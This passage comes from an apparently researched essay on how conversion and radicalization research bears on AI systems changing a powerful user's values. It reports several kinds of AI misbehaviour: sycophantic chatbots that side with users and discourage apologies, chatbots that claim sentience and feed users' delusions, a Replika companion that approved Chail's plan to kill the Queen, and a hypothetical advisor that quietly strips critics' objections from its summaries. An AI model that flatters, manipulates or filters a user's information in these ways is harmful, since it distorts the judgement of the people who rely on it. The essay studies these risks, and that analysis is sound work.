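An outsider can hold someone back only if they are close enough to notice, matter enough to the convert, and find out in time. Most of the converts in the 1965 study had nobody like that. Some had recently moved and were out of touch with their families. One convert, Lester, was well known in several religious groups but had no close friends in them. Others had friends who were religious seekers and encouraged them to look further into the doctrine. One German immigrant was strongly attached to his mother in Germany, but he had firmly accepted the group's beliefs months before he wrote to her about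 it and she disowned him.

An objection made after someone has converted may even strengthen the new commitment. A newly converted soldier in Oklahoma wrote to his family about the movement, and his mother replied that he was a fanatic. He called her reply the deepest hurt he had ever experienced, but then compared it with the rejection Jesus suffered and decided he now understood God's grief better. He could now use his new beliefs to explain why people he loved would oppose them.

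### People who believed but went home

*Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980), a later study of the same movement, provides better evidence. The psychiatrist Marc Galanter tested people at several points during 21-day workshop sequences that introduced them to the Unification Church. After the first two days, 71 percent left. Those who stayed felt closer to the group and accepted more of its creed than those who left. Another 20 percent dropped out later, and 9 percent joined. The late dropouts believed the church's teachings as much as the joiners did and felt as attached to the group, but the joiners had weaker personal ties outside the group.

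Unlike most conversion studies, this one includes people who nearly joined but dropped out late. The joiners and the late dropouts scored the same on belief and attachment, so neither measure seems to explain who joined.

The study can't show that weak ties caused people to join, because Galanter observed those ties rather than assigning them. People with few ties may also have been new in town or out of work, and so freer to move in with a religious community. Someone with a job and a family has reasons to go home even if nobody there cares what she believes. The comparison also covers only 9 joiners and 20 late dropouts out of every hundred people who started, so the tests could have missed a modest difference in belief.

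Galanter's result concerns who joined, not whose values changed. The late dropouts accepted the creed but left anyway, much as the student did. Similarly, a minister's husband might stop her from resigning to serve a new cause without persuading her that the cause is unimportant. His objection could still eventually weaken her commitment, if it fades when she doesn't act on it, as the student's did.

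### When nobody objects

Outside ties restrain people only if the outsiders disapprove of what they see. Respectable movements therefore have little need to isolate their members, as Greil and Rudy's comparison suggested. A wife may find it odd if her husband starts chanting for half an hour each morning, but she has much less reason to object than if he wanted to hand over his wages and move into a shared flat. Galanter's finding comes from a movement that asked for sacrifices of that kind, and it may not hold for groups that ask for little.

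Someone whose values changed through talking to an AI system would probably give her family just as little cause for alarm. If the change took two years, her husband might never see enough of it at once to object, even if he would have objected to the whole change.

### Exclusion and values that people refuse to trade

Isolation might also affect values more directly, because people feel hurt when others shut them out. Pretus, Hamid and colleagues (2018), in *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism*, tested this using sacred values, which a person refuses to trade for money or other material benefits. They surveyed 535 young Moroccan men in and around Barcelona, 267 of whom said they were willing to use violence, or help others use it, for aims that jihadist groups promote, such as a single caliphate for all Muslims. The researchers then scanned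 the brains of 38 volunteers from this group.

Each man first rated, from 1 to 7, how willing he was to fight and die for six of his sacred values and for six values that he would give up in return for something like better economic conditions for his community. He then played Cyberball, an online ball-tossing game, for about two minutes with three computer-controlled players. They had Spanish names and faces, and he thought they were other young men. Half of the participants received the ball a third of the time, and the other half received it only twice in 30 throws. Afterwards they rated the same values again inside the scanner.

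Before the game, the men rated their willingness to fight and die at an average of 4.7 for sacred values and 3.3 for nonsacred ones. Exclusion increased their willingness to fight and die for nonsacred values but had no similar effect for sacred values, although those ratings also had plenty of room to rise. Men who received their share of throws showed no such change. In the excluded men, a brain region that earlier research had linked to retrieving rules also responded to nonsacred values more like it responded to sacred ones.

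In this experiment, exclusion made the men readier to fight for things they already cared about, but it did not measurably turn ordinary values into sacred ones. When the researchers offered the trades again, the excluded men refused them for an average of 1.54 of their six nonsacred values and the other men for 1.25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 27 men took this second test, so it could have missed a real effect.

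The experiment has other limits. Pretus and colleagues studied a small group of men chosen for their sympathy with violence, and measured only what the men said they would do when asked minutes after a game. Being snubbed by strangers is also quite different from losing touch with friends who disagree with you, so the result is only indirect evidence about whether such friends protect anyone's values.

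Disagreement may have more influence when it comes from one's own side. *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* reports brain scans of supporters of a radical Islamist group in Barcelona as they reacted to their peers' ratings of values they had also rated. When the ratings conflicted, participants who were more sensitive to peer influence showed more activity in a region that earlier research had linked to weighing drawbacks and consequences. The researchers took this as a sign that people can become more flexible in how they defend a sacred value, which is still far from giving it up.

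A change of company may not undo a firm commitment. *What Sustains Wars* describes a study of jihadists and violent gang members in 35 Spanish prisons, where both lived apart from their former associates. After an average of nearly five years, the gang members felt less at one with their gang and its code of honour, while the jihadists felt as close as before to their group and their religion. However, the jihadists' "group" in this study was Muslims in general, and Muslim prisoners who were not jihadists came to feel closer to it over time. Prison may therefore have cut the gang members off from their group much more completely.

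### Removing, replacing and filtering

An AI system could reduce a decision-maker's contact with disagreement in several ways. It could encourage her to distrust or avoid people who disagree with her. It could replace them, if she brings it the problems she used to bring to a friend. Or it could filter what they say, for example by summarizing their memos and drafting her replies, so that she still sees them every day but hears only a weaker version of their objections.

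Ordinary chatbots often encourage contact with other people, the opposite of the isolation that people fear most from cults. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analysed messages from the four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. According to its automated classifiers, the text version of ChatGPT reminded people of the value of human connection in about 23 percent of its messages and suggested social activities in about 15 percent. A developer could build a chatbot that isolates people, but these figures don't suggest that chatbots do so by default.

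The same trial is relevant to whether chatbots replace contact with people. Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a format (text or one of two voices) and a subject (a set personal topic, a set impersonal topic or anything the participant liked). Over the four weeks, people became slightly less lonely on average, but they also spent slightly less time with other people. Because every participant used a chatbot, the researchers could not rule out other causes of these changes, such as holidays or the time of year.

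People who talked to the chatbot for longer ended the month lonelier and with less human contact, even after the researchers adjusted for their initial levels of both. But participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose closest friend moved away during the study would probably have seen fewer people and used the chatbot more, without the chatbot causing either. Use was also fairly light, averaging just over five minutes a day across participants and less than 28 for the most frequent user.

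For the same amount of use, however, people assigned to the voice versions were less lonely at the end than people assigned to text, though this advantage disappeared with longer daily use. Participants who felt that the chatbot recognized their emotions and cared about them socialized more by the end, while those who saw it as a friend socialized less. The study did not assign these perceptions, so they may reflect what the participants were already like.

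### Being told you were right

Sycophancy could lead people to lose relationships even if they spend as much time with others as before. Someone who has quarrelled with a friend often needs to apologize to keep the friend, and an AI system that takes her side makes an apology seem unnecessary. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. They also gave the models posts from a Reddit forum where readers judge who is at fault in a dispute. The models sided with the poster in 51 percent of the cases where readers had blamed the poster.

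Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute and read either a reply that took their side or one that agreed with the Reddit readers that they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in a live chat with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. People who received sycophantic replies were 28 and 21 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship in the two imagined-dispute experiments, and 10 percent less willing in the live chat. They were also more convinced that they had been right.

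Telling participants that a reply came from an AI system rather than from another person made no difference. Knowing that they are talking to a machine may therefore give users little protection. Sycophantic replies had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, and a leader who turns to an AI system because it has no stake in office politics could easily see it as objective.

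These figures measure what people intended to do after one exchange, and Cheng and colleagues did not follow up to see who apologized. In the imagined disputes, part of the gap must come from the comparison reply, which told people that they were in the wrong. The smaller effect in the live chats is probably the better guide to everyday use. It could still matter to someone in power, because the person she has quarrelled with is often the one who told her she was mistaken, and she loses that critic if they never make peace.

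### Three weeks of agreement

Some of the same researchers ran a longer study. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to one of four groups for three weeks. People in three of the groups each had 12 conversations with an AI system about personal matters, such as whether to end a friendship. One group's system was sycophantic, another's was neutral and offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the third's challenged people's views. The fourth group had no AI system. The table compares the sycophantic version with the neutral one.

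| Outcome | Sycophantic AI compared with neutral AI |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions (7-point scale) | Lower: 5.51 against 5.70 |
| Preference for close friends and family over the AI as a source of advice (7-point scale) | Smaller by 0.37 points |
| How much better people understood them than the AI did, in their own view | 0.13 points, against 0.56 |
| Time spent with other people | No detectable difference |
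| Feeling understood by other people | No detectable difference |
| Intellectual humility (readiness to accept that one may be wrong) | No detectable difference |

After three weeks, people who used the sycophantic version saw their friends as much as before and felt as well understood by them, but enjoyed their company slightly less. They still narrowly preferred to take personal problems to people. The drop in satisfaction was small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had preregistered it only as an exploratory measure, so the result needs replication. The study used a version of GPT-4o from late 2024, and newer models may flatter users more or less.

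A shorter experiment in the same paper may be more relevant to outside ties. Ibrahim and colleagues had 592 people discuss a personal problem with a sycophantic or a neutral AI system, then asked about a friend, relative or partner they would normally consult. People who had talked to the sycophantic system expected to need more effort to make this person understand them, and were more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough. Both effects were small, and the researchers did not check whether people went on to talk to that person. If they don't, that person is in the same position as the German immigrant's mother, who was still close to her son but did not know there was anything to object to.

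One result seems inconsistent with the experiments on repairing conflicts. In a further study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI system did not make them blame the other person in a dispute more, or consider that person's view less, than a conversation with a neutral one did. This may be partly because the comparison was with a neutral system. If people apologize mainly when someone tells them they were wrong, a neutral system that never tells them this will leave them about as willing to apologize as a flattering one.

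It is also unclear who is most at risk. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the effects were stronger among people with weaker social ties. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, expect isolation to matter a lot, at least for people with mental illness. They describe a loop in which a lonely person talks to a chatbot more, has fewer chances to check his beliefs against other people's, and becomes surer of them, while the chatbot adapts its replies to what he has said. They base this on clinical experience, press reports and 300 simulated conversations in which one copy of a model played a suspicious user and another played the chatbot. Each side's paranoia increased the other's, but no people took part. Both could be right, since three weeks of short conversations with ordinary adults would be unlikely to reveal a rare and severe effect.

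### What gets left out

Filtering is harder to detect than removal or replacement because the person's relationships look the same from outside. Suppose three officials write long memos against a minister's plan, and her AI advisor condenses a week's papers into a page. If it reduces their case to "some concerns over cost", she will not learn how strong the case was, and the officials will assume she read it and disagreed. A researcher who counted her meetings or asked whether she was lonely would find nothing wrong.

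Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* that the chatbot format encourages this loss of contact. A search engine returns a list of sources that may contradict each other, whereas a chatbot usually gives one answer, rarely signals that the answer is open to dispute, and may leave out counterarguments without the user knowing. The argument is plausible, but they did not measure whether chatbot users come across fewer opposing views. A user can also ask a chatbot for the best case against her own plan and get it in seconds, which few search engines could match.

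There is some direct evidence that flattering replies leave out the other side. In an exploratory analysis in a 2025 preprint of their study of conflicts, Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies from AI models were less likely than other replies to mention the other person in the dispute or to consider how that person might see it. Someone who relied on such replies could work beside a critic every day and seldom have to think about the critic's reasons.

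An AI system can also be set up to disagree, which could help a person whose staff have stopped arguing with her. But many users would not choose it. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try the sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions without labels, 54.6 percent preferred to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging version were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Disagreement from an AI system is also easy to escape. Dohnány and colleagues point out that a user who dislikes how a chatbot behaves can give it new instructions or start a new conversation. It would have been harder for the student who gave up Moon's group to ignore his wife.

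## A new identity, confirmed by costly acts

The student who left Moon's group for his wife's sake had only just begun to profess its doctrine. If he had spent five years as one of its missionaries, leaving would have meant losing much of his identity, as well as his friends in the group. Sociologists have looked for this kind of change in identity in how converts talk about their lives, while radicalization researchers have asked what people will do, and give up, for a cause.

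### Four marks of a convert

Snow and Machalek proposed four signs of conversion, based on how members of Nichiren Shoshu talked and reasoned. They did not rely on public declarations of faith, because groups press newcomers to make them.

Converts rewrite their biographies. One 16-year-old said that before she joined she had thought only about weekends, her boyfriend and getting high, and that what had seemed cool was really phony. A married couple who had believed they were happy decided after converting that illusions had kept them from seeing each other clearly. Everyone reinterprets the past to some extent, but Snow and Machalek argue that converts do it far more and sometimes, without meaning to deceive anyone, add events that never happened.

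Converts also adopt one master explanation for events. A 25-year-old man who had drifted from job to job blamed other people for it before he converted, and afterward blamed only himself and his karma. The writer Arthur Koestler recalled feeling, when he became a communist in 1931, that there was now an answer to every question. Converts to religious and self-improvement movements tend to start blaming themselves for their troubles, while converts to political movements tend to start blaming the system.

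Converts refuse to compare their faith with others. When a recruit remarked that winning new members for Nichiren Shoshu was just like witnessing for Jesus, a convert of several years told him that the two were nothing alike, because recruiting for Nichiren Shoshu was an act of mercy and witnessing was pressure. A believer who accepts such comparisons has to treat the faith as one option among several, and could end up preferring another.

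Finally, the role of convert takes over the person's other roles. An aspiring tennis player who had come to see the game as a joke said that recent tournaments had felt like playing for world peace. The parents of another convert found him more pleasant to be around than before, but complained that he related almost everything they said to karma or chanting.

Snow and Machalek also count it as conversion when a belief that someone already holds moves from the edge of their life to the centre, as when a nominal Christian becomes a fervent one. A powerful person may be more likely to change in this way than by adopting a new belief. For example, a president who has always cared a little about national glory could come to judge everything by it, and an advisor could encourage this without teaching him anything new.

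The sociologists Clifford Staples and Armand Mauss tested the four marks on evangelical Christians in 1987. They found that strongly committed people who had grown up in the faith showed every mark except the rewritten biography, which only converts showed. The other three marks therefore seem to measure commitment, whatever its source. This is less of a problem for studying value change, because a person who shows those marks now but did not two years ago has still changed.

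A bigger problem is that people can learn to talk like converts. A group that can press a doubter into declaring his faith can also teach him to explain his life by karma. The best reply is that Snow heard members talk in many settings during his fieldwork, and a member who is only performing has little reason to keep it up at dinner with parents who find it irritating.

### Significance, fusion and small steps

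The psychologist Arie Kruglanski and his colleagues explain violent extremism by a need, a narrative and a network. The need is to matter, in one's own eyes and in other people's, and humiliation or a chance of glory can make it urgent. The narrative presents a cause, and violence on its behalf, as the way to matter. The network is made up of people who already accept the narrative, make it believable and admire those who act on it.

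The theory implies that the deepest goal may not change. A man who joins an armed group to feel important already wanted to feel important, and has only found a new way to do so. His commitment to the cause becomes terminal, in the sense used here, if he would still serve it without being admired for it.

Critics object that the need to matter is so broad that a researcher can find it in almost anyone's biography. Kruglanski answers that everyone has the need, and that the narrative and the network determine where it leads. In a 2017 study of 1,496 Americans with extreme views, Katarzyna Jasko, Gary LaFree and Kruglanski found that those who had suffered certain personal or professional failures, or had radical friends, were more likely to have used violence. Everyone in that sample was already an extremist, so the study helps explain which extremists turn violent but provides little evidence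 about how they acquired their goals.

Identity fusion is a more specific idea, developed by the psychologists William Swann and Ángel Gómez and later taken up by the anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse. A fused person feels at one with a group, so an attack on it feels like an attack on him, but he keeps a strong sense of himself as an individual. In the original test, people choose one of five drawings of a small circle, representing them, and a large circle, representing the group. The circles are separate in the first drawing, and the small one is entirely inside the large one in the last. People who choose the last drawing count as fused.

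Whitehouse, Swann and colleagues used this test on 179 Libyan revolutionaries during the 2011 uprising. Almost all were fused with both their families and their battalions. When asked which bond was strongest, 45 percent of the front-line fighters chose their battalion over their family, compared with 28 percent of those who provided support behind the lines.

The survey cannot show whether fighting together strengthened the bond or whether the most attached men went to the front. Critics also ask whether fusion is more than a strong form of ordinary group loyalty. Swann and Gómez reply that in their experiments fusion predicts willingness to die for a group better than standard measures of loyalty do, although that willingness is mostly what people say they would do in imagined situations. Fusion also need not involve deep values, because a man can be fused with his battalion and care little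 about the kind of government it is fighting for. Whitehouse traces fusion largely to shared painful experiences. An AI system cannot suffer alongside a prime minister during a war, but she might still feel that it had gone through it with her.

The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko think researchers should keep opinion and action apart, and they picture each as a pyramid. The opinion pyramid has people with no interest in the cause at the bottom, then sympathizers, then people who justify violence, and at the top people who feel a personal duty to take part in it. The action pyramid runs from people who do nothing, through legal activists and people who break the law, to terrorists. A person can be high on one pyramid and low on the other, and does not have to climb either level by level.

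One proposed path to radicalization is a series of small steps. Someone lends a flat for a meeting, then stores a box, then drives a car, and each act differs so little from the last that refusing would mean admitting the earlier ones were wrong. The model for this path is Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which people gave what they thought were electric shocks that rose by only 15 volts at a time.

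Peter Neumann, who studies terrorism, objected in 2013 that separating belief from action hides how much political ideas shape what extremists do. McCauley and Moskalenko do not deny that ideas matter, but they argue that far more people justify political violence than commit it, and that some commit it for friends, money or excitement. Measuring opinion and action separately lets a researcher find out how often they go together.

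### Acting before believing

In 1975 the sociologist Robert Balch and a colleague secretly joined the UFO cult that Greil and Rudy later included in their comparison. Balch reported that newcomers picked up the group's vocabulary and manner within days. Their families saw a sudden change of personality, but many members still had private doubts. He concluded that newcomers first learn to act like converts, and that real conviction comes later, if at all.

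Most of these members eventually left, so the case could equally show that acting a part does not produce belief. But some stayed for two decades, and several who had joined in the 1970s were among the 39 members of the movement, by then called Heaven's Gate, who killed themselves in 1997. Researchers cannot tell whether years of acting the part convinced these people or whether they believed more than the others from the start.

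Ziad Munson found a similar order of events in ordinary politics. For *The Making of Pro-Life Activists* (2008), he interviewed American anti-abortion activists and people who had not become active. Nearly half of the activists had been indifferent, undecided or in favour of legal abortion when they first took part. Typically, a friend or fellow churchgoer had invited them to an event when their lives were changing, for instance after a move, and they formed firm views while taking part.

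Snow and Machalek's first mark gives a reason to doubt these accounts. A campaigner who says she used to be on the other side is telling a classic conversion story, and she may exaggerate how far she has come. In Munson's favour, "a friend asked me along" is a rather unheroic beginning, and the friend can often confirm it.

A public act can produce a belief partly by changing what other people expect. Snow and Machalek note that when someone speaks for a cause in public, others start to treat her as a supporter and expect her to remain one. She also has to explain to herself why she spoke, and the most comfortable explanation is that she believed what she said. The act also brings her new company, which can help a conversion last. The eighteenth-century preacher George Whitefield drew large crowds but did not organize his listeners, while John Wesley put his into small groups that met regularly.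 Near the end of his life, Whitefield admitted that Wesley had kept his converts, whereas his own people were "a rope of sand".

An AI system could start this process without persuading anyone. If it drafts a minister's speech with a stronger commitment than she had planned to make, and she delivers it, her party, the press and foreign governments will hold her to that commitment. A human speechwriter could put her under the same pressure, but would be easier to identify and question afterwards.

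### What sacrifice does

In *Commitment and Community* (1972), Rosabeth Moss Kanter compared 30 American communes founded before the Civil War, nine of which lasted at least 25 years. Those nine had more often required members to give up things such as alcohol, meat, sex or private property than the others had. Kanter argued that sacrifice strengthens commitment because people who have given up a lot to belong have a reason to see membership as valuable.

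The economist Laurence Iannaccone gave a different explanation in the 1990s. He argued that strict demands keep out people who would enjoy a group's company and support without contributing. Those who remain are more committed on average, which makes the group livelier and more valuable to everyone in it. This selection effect could occur without any member changing his values, and Kanter's comparison of communes cannot rule it out.

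A laboratory experiment suggests that sacrifice can itself increase commitment, so selection is not the only explanation. In 1959 Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills randomly assigned women students to an embarrassing initiation, a mild one or none before they could join a discussion group. The students then heard a deliberately dull discussion, and those who had been through the embarrassing initiation rated it most highly. Because assignment was random, they were not keener to begin with. But the sacrifice took only minutes, and liking a dull discussion group is a much smaller change than living for a new purpose. Selection and sacrifice probably both contribute to commitment in religious groups, but nobody knows how much of the commitment in a strict church comes from each.

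Sacrifice also helps explain why people hold on to an identity that has harmed them. If a man who lost his marriage over a mission stops believing the mission was real, he has to accept that he lost his marriage for nothing.

### Delusion and a sane change of values

The most detailed records of people taking on a new identity in conversation with an AI system come from users with delusions. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that stays fixed despite conflicting evidence. It is therefore mainly a mistake about what is true, whereas a terminal commitment concerns what is worth wanting. Someone who becomes convinced that he has invented faster-than-light travel may still want what he wanted before, such as being useful and admired. If he sees the error, he can return to his old life with the same aims. By contrast, a sane person who comes to put God above her family's comfort need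 not be wrong about any checkable fact.

The two can overlap, since a person who falsely believes he is a prophet may also take on a prophet's aims and keep some of them after the belief fades. The records below therefore help show how a chatbot can confirm a new identity, but they cannot show whether, or how often, it would change a healthy person's values.

### The chat logs of 19 users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Some came through a support group, and journalists had already written about several of them. The researchers used a language model to search every message for 28 kinds of content, and checked its classifications by hand on a sample of 560 messages.

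In all but one of the logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. On average, it did so in about 21 percent of its messages. This figure is fairly reliable, since human raters agreed with 13 of the 14 examples they checked. All 19 users wrote at some point as if the chatbot were sentient. When a user treated it as a person, it was more likely to claim sentience within the next three messages, so the user and the chatbot were confirming each other's roles.

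Users in the logs also took on many grand missions. About half of the users developed supposed scientific discoveries, and one of them decided to tell space agencies that he or she could see into the future. Another user tried to create a church and wrote at length as a prophet who would unite figures from several religions. A third user began by asking for career advice and later planned a wedding with a character that the chatbot played.

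According to the model's count, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5 percent of their messages. That number is probably much too high, because human raters rejected nine of the 13 examples they checked. But it did happen, for example when one chatbot compared a user to Einstein.

Moore and colleagues kept only logs that showed signs of delusion, so these percentages can't be generalized to ordinary users. The logs also don't show what the same people would have come to believe without a chatbot, although *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model of the same logs to study how user and chatbot influence each other.

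Most of the messages whose source is known came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested other models by replaying passages from 18 of the users' logs and having each model write the next reply. GPT-5.4's replies showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming sentience, 16 percent of the time. The original replies did so 86 percent of the time, but the passages had been chosen because they were especially bad. The fairer comparison is with GPT-4o's score when it was run again, which was only 50 percent. Some other models did worse, including Gemini 2.5 Pro at 64 percent. The test measures one reply at a time, so it cannot show whether a newer model would have led the user to the same point over several months.

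*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger set of cases, drawn from 185 reports that users, relatives and friends had sent to a support group. Clinically experienced raters judged that 102 clearly described delusions. Of these, 58 involved grandiose beliefs, 47 a belief that the AI was conscious, and 18 religious themes. Nobody verified the reports, and the form for relatives and friends asked directly whether the person had called the AI conscious, which may have made that belief look more common relative to the others.

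In these cases, friends and relatives could often see that the flattery was false. That check is weaker for a head of government, because a chatbot that tells her that her decisions will shape history is right. She and her staff would struggle to tell when an accurate remark about her office had turned into a belief about her destiny.

### The Chail case and self-declared prophets

On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had spent weeks discussing his plans with "Sarai", an AI companion on the app Replika. He told it he was a trained assassin who would avenge historical British atrocities. It replied approvingly, assured him that he was well trained and said the plan could work. *Hallucinating with AI* (Osler, 2025) cites the 2023 court case.

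Chail had his aim before he started using Replika. According to reports of the court proceedings, he had already applied for police and military jobs to get close to the royal family. The companion confirmed the identity that went with this aim. In Kruglanski's terms, Chail already had the need and the narrative, and a single piece of software took the place of the network. He was diagnosed with psychosis after his arrest, so the case is poor evidence about how a sane person's values might change.

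Journalists have collected other accounts of spiritual missions. In the KQED podcast episode *AI Prophets and Spiritual Delusions*, Rolling Stone reporter Miles Klee describes a man who began by using a chatbot to write messages to his wife, moved on to philosophical questions, and came to believe he could save the universe. Another man became convinced through ChatGPT that an approaching storm was an apocalypse, drove out to rescue people and never came back. These accounts come mostly from relatives and do not establish how much the chatbot contributed.

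Some people announce their new role online. One woman told her viewers that two chatbots called her "the Oracle" because she talks to God. She has denied having delusions, and people in many religions say they speak with God. Whatever her state of mind, hundreds of thousands of people a day were watching, and a claim made in front of that many people is hard to take back. An audience can therefore create some of the same pressure to keep to a new role that a congregation would. But it offers much less companionship, and many of her viewers had come to mock her.

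### Retelling a life to a listener that remembers

People work out the story of their lives partly by telling it to others. Osler (2025) explains in *Knowing oneself through and with AI* that listeners shape the story through what they ask about, praise and doubt. Osler's sister, for example, would agree that Osler is bossy but would doubt her if she called herself quiet. Unlike a diary, a chatbot can also shape the story by responding. If it calls a user brave for having an awkward conversation at work, she may start to see both the conversation and herself as brave.

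Stored memory lets a chatbot carry such an interpretation from one conversation to the next. Suppose a minister mentions that she entered politics by accident, and the chatbot answers that her whole life seems to have prepared her for it. If the chatbot remembers this exchange, it may build on that answer months later when she asks whether to stand for the leadership, and by then the idea may feel like a fact about her. This would be the rewriting of biography that Snow and Machalek describe, but it would happen in private, without a congregation.

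Osler sees two opposite dangers in this. Users may defer to the chatbot's version of their lives because it seems impartial and well informed. Or they may have too much control over the chatbot, choosing what to tell it and rewarding agreement so that it confirms the story they prefer. In both cases they lose the skepticism a friend might offer.

Her argument is philosophical, and the evidence for it is thin. Morrin and colleagues found that in most of the 86 reports that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. In April of that year, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations and also released an update that it soon admitted was too sycophantic. Memory could explain the timing, but so could sycophancy, and the number of chatbot users was also growing. The replay tests in *DelusionEval* provide somewhat better evidence. Adding 100 earlier messages from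 the same conversation raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about four percentage points, even after the researchers controlled for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way. However, those tests used full transcripts, while a memory feature may retain only selected details.

A chatbot's memory could also help correct a rewritten past, because it can include a record of what someone said at the time. Some of the logs that Moore and colleagues collected cover more than two years. A minister who now believes she always put the nation above her family could ask her AI advisor what she told it three years ago. This would work only if the advisor quoted her accurately, and a sycophantic one might give her the version she now prefers.

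## Repeated, all-day exposure to one interpretation

Five of the first Americans to accept Moon's doctrine remained verbal converts for many months, and Lofland and Stark thought the five lacked only intensive interaction. On this account, daily contact with committed believers mattered because it changed how a new convert understood ordinary events and what happened when he began to doubt.

The doctrine described history as a battle between good and evil spirits, and members saw those spirits at work in the weather, in the latest disaster and in even the small, moment-to-moment events of their own lives. A convert who lived with believers could hear an explanation as each thing happened, whereas someone who heard the doctrine once a week would have had to apply it alone the rest of the time. If a stranger was rude to the convert in a shop, for example, a housemate might tell her that evening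 which side had sent him. These explanations put her at the centre of the battle and implied that the world was about to end, so each one gave her another reason to devote herself to the cause.

Believers were also present when a convert's faith weakened. One of the five, whom Lofland and Stark called Minnie Mae, recalled that when somebody wavered, others who were not wavering carried that person through the "attack of Satan". Explaining doubt this way taught converts to take it as a sign that Satan was real rather than that the doctrine was false.

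### Moving in with the believers

Minnie Mae and two other early converts, Bertha and Alice, were neighbours in a hamlet of half a dozen houses about seven miles from the university town. The other two converts were Alice's husband, Merwin, and his workmate Elmer. When Kim, the missionary, moved in with Alice and Merwin, Elmer did too, and all five converts now saw her every day. They came to give the group everything they had gradually, and only after this daily contact began.

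The move helps to show whether close contact causes commitment or results from it, because Bertha and Minnie Mae did not decide where Kim lived. Their growing enthusiasm was therefore not the reason they saw more of her. However, Kim may have moved when she sensed that they were ready. The five friends also influenced one another, so they are closer to one case than to five independent ones.

The older sister of the German immigrant whose mother disowned him changed even faster. She became interested in the doctrine while living in a private apartment, and members pressed her for about 11 months to move into their communal house. Within two months of moving in, she went from lukewarm belief to total dedication. She had been reserved, but in her second month there she described her new life ecstatically and asked why she had not given up her self-centred one earlier. She later returned to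 Germany as a missionary.

She had agreed to give up her home by the time she moved in, which suggests her commitment was growing before the immersion began. Her account of her new life is also weak evidence, because she gave it while living among people who would have been glad to hear it. Her going to Germany as a missionary is better evidence, because it took her away from the house.

The members believed that living together worked. They gave the highest priority to persuading verbal converts, and even people who were only interested, to move in. Most verbal converts became total converts within a few weeks or months, though some took a year or more. Those who accepted the doctrine but had little contact with the core group remained sympathetic spectators. The lack of contact may have kept them spectators, or they may have avoided contact because they were less convinced.

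### The same exposure, different results

People can respond very differently to the same exposure. In one study of a spiritualist association, a researcher spent 18 months in a new group with five other recruits, while a colleague outside the group checked the interpretations. The group met for two or three hours every week in a candlelit room, where members held hands, recited an invitation to the spirits and tried to let the dead speak through them. The leader also passed on messages from her own spirit guide.

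As in Moon's group, the leader had an explanation for almost everything. When the guides gave members false information, they later said it had been a test of trust. One woman accepted this and was pleased to have passed. A man who received a similar explanation grew tired of being misled for his own good and left. He still believed that spirits existed but no longer trusted the messages.

Members also took part in the rituals before they believed in them, much as Balch's UFO cultists did. After one session, the researcher told the group that the researcher's own performance had involved no spirit, but the leader insisted that it had shown a remarkable talent. Another member then admitted that she had not channelled a spirit either, and asked whether any of it was real.

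The researchers counted two of the five recruits as converts. Two others accepted parts of the teaching and attended only occasionally, and the man who had tired of the tests did not convert. The count is uncertain because the researchers also wrote that one of the two converts dropped out after failing to reach her dead mother. They thought the converts had started with beliefs closest to the association's, which would be a selection effect.

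Five people are too few to support any estimate, and a few hours a week is much less exposure than Moon's followers had. But the man's departure suggests that although a doctrine that explains everything can protect a believer from doubt, it can also put someone off once he notices that its defenders would accept no evidence against it.

### A lottery for immersion

In both of these groups, people had some choice about how deeply to immerse themselves. *Estimating the Impact of the Hajj* (Clingingsmith, Khwaja and Kremer, 2009) examines a case where chance largely determined who took part in the Hajj, the Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca. The rituals last five days, but most of the Pakistani pilgrims in the study said they had spent 40 days worshipping in Mecca and Medina. More than two million people from over a hundred countries take part each year, many in the same plain white clothing.

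Saudi Arabia limits the number of Hajj visas, and Pakistan's government allocates most of its share by lottery. Nearly 135,000 people entered the lottery for the January 2006 Hajj, and 59 percent won. Five to eight months after the pilgrimage, the researchers interviewed 1,605 Sunni applicants in Punjab province, both winners and losers.

Ninety-nine percent of the winners went, but so did 11 percent of the losers, who got visas in other ways. Clingingsmith and colleagues compared winners with losers, because comparing everyone who went with everyone who stayed home would have brought back the problem of self-selection. Winning raised the chance of going by only 88 percentage points, so they divided the differences between winners and losers by 0.88. For example, if winners were 4.4 points more likely than losers to hold some opinion, the estimated effect of going would be 5 points.

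The table gives some of the estimated effects.

| Opinion | Without the Hajj | With the Hajj |
|---|---|---|
| Osama bin Laden's goals are wrong | 6.8% | 13.1% |
| His methods are wrong | 16% | 21% |
| Peace with India is important | 91% | 96% |
| Women are spiritually better than men | 11% | 17% |
| Would like their daughters or granddaughters to work | 54% | 60% |

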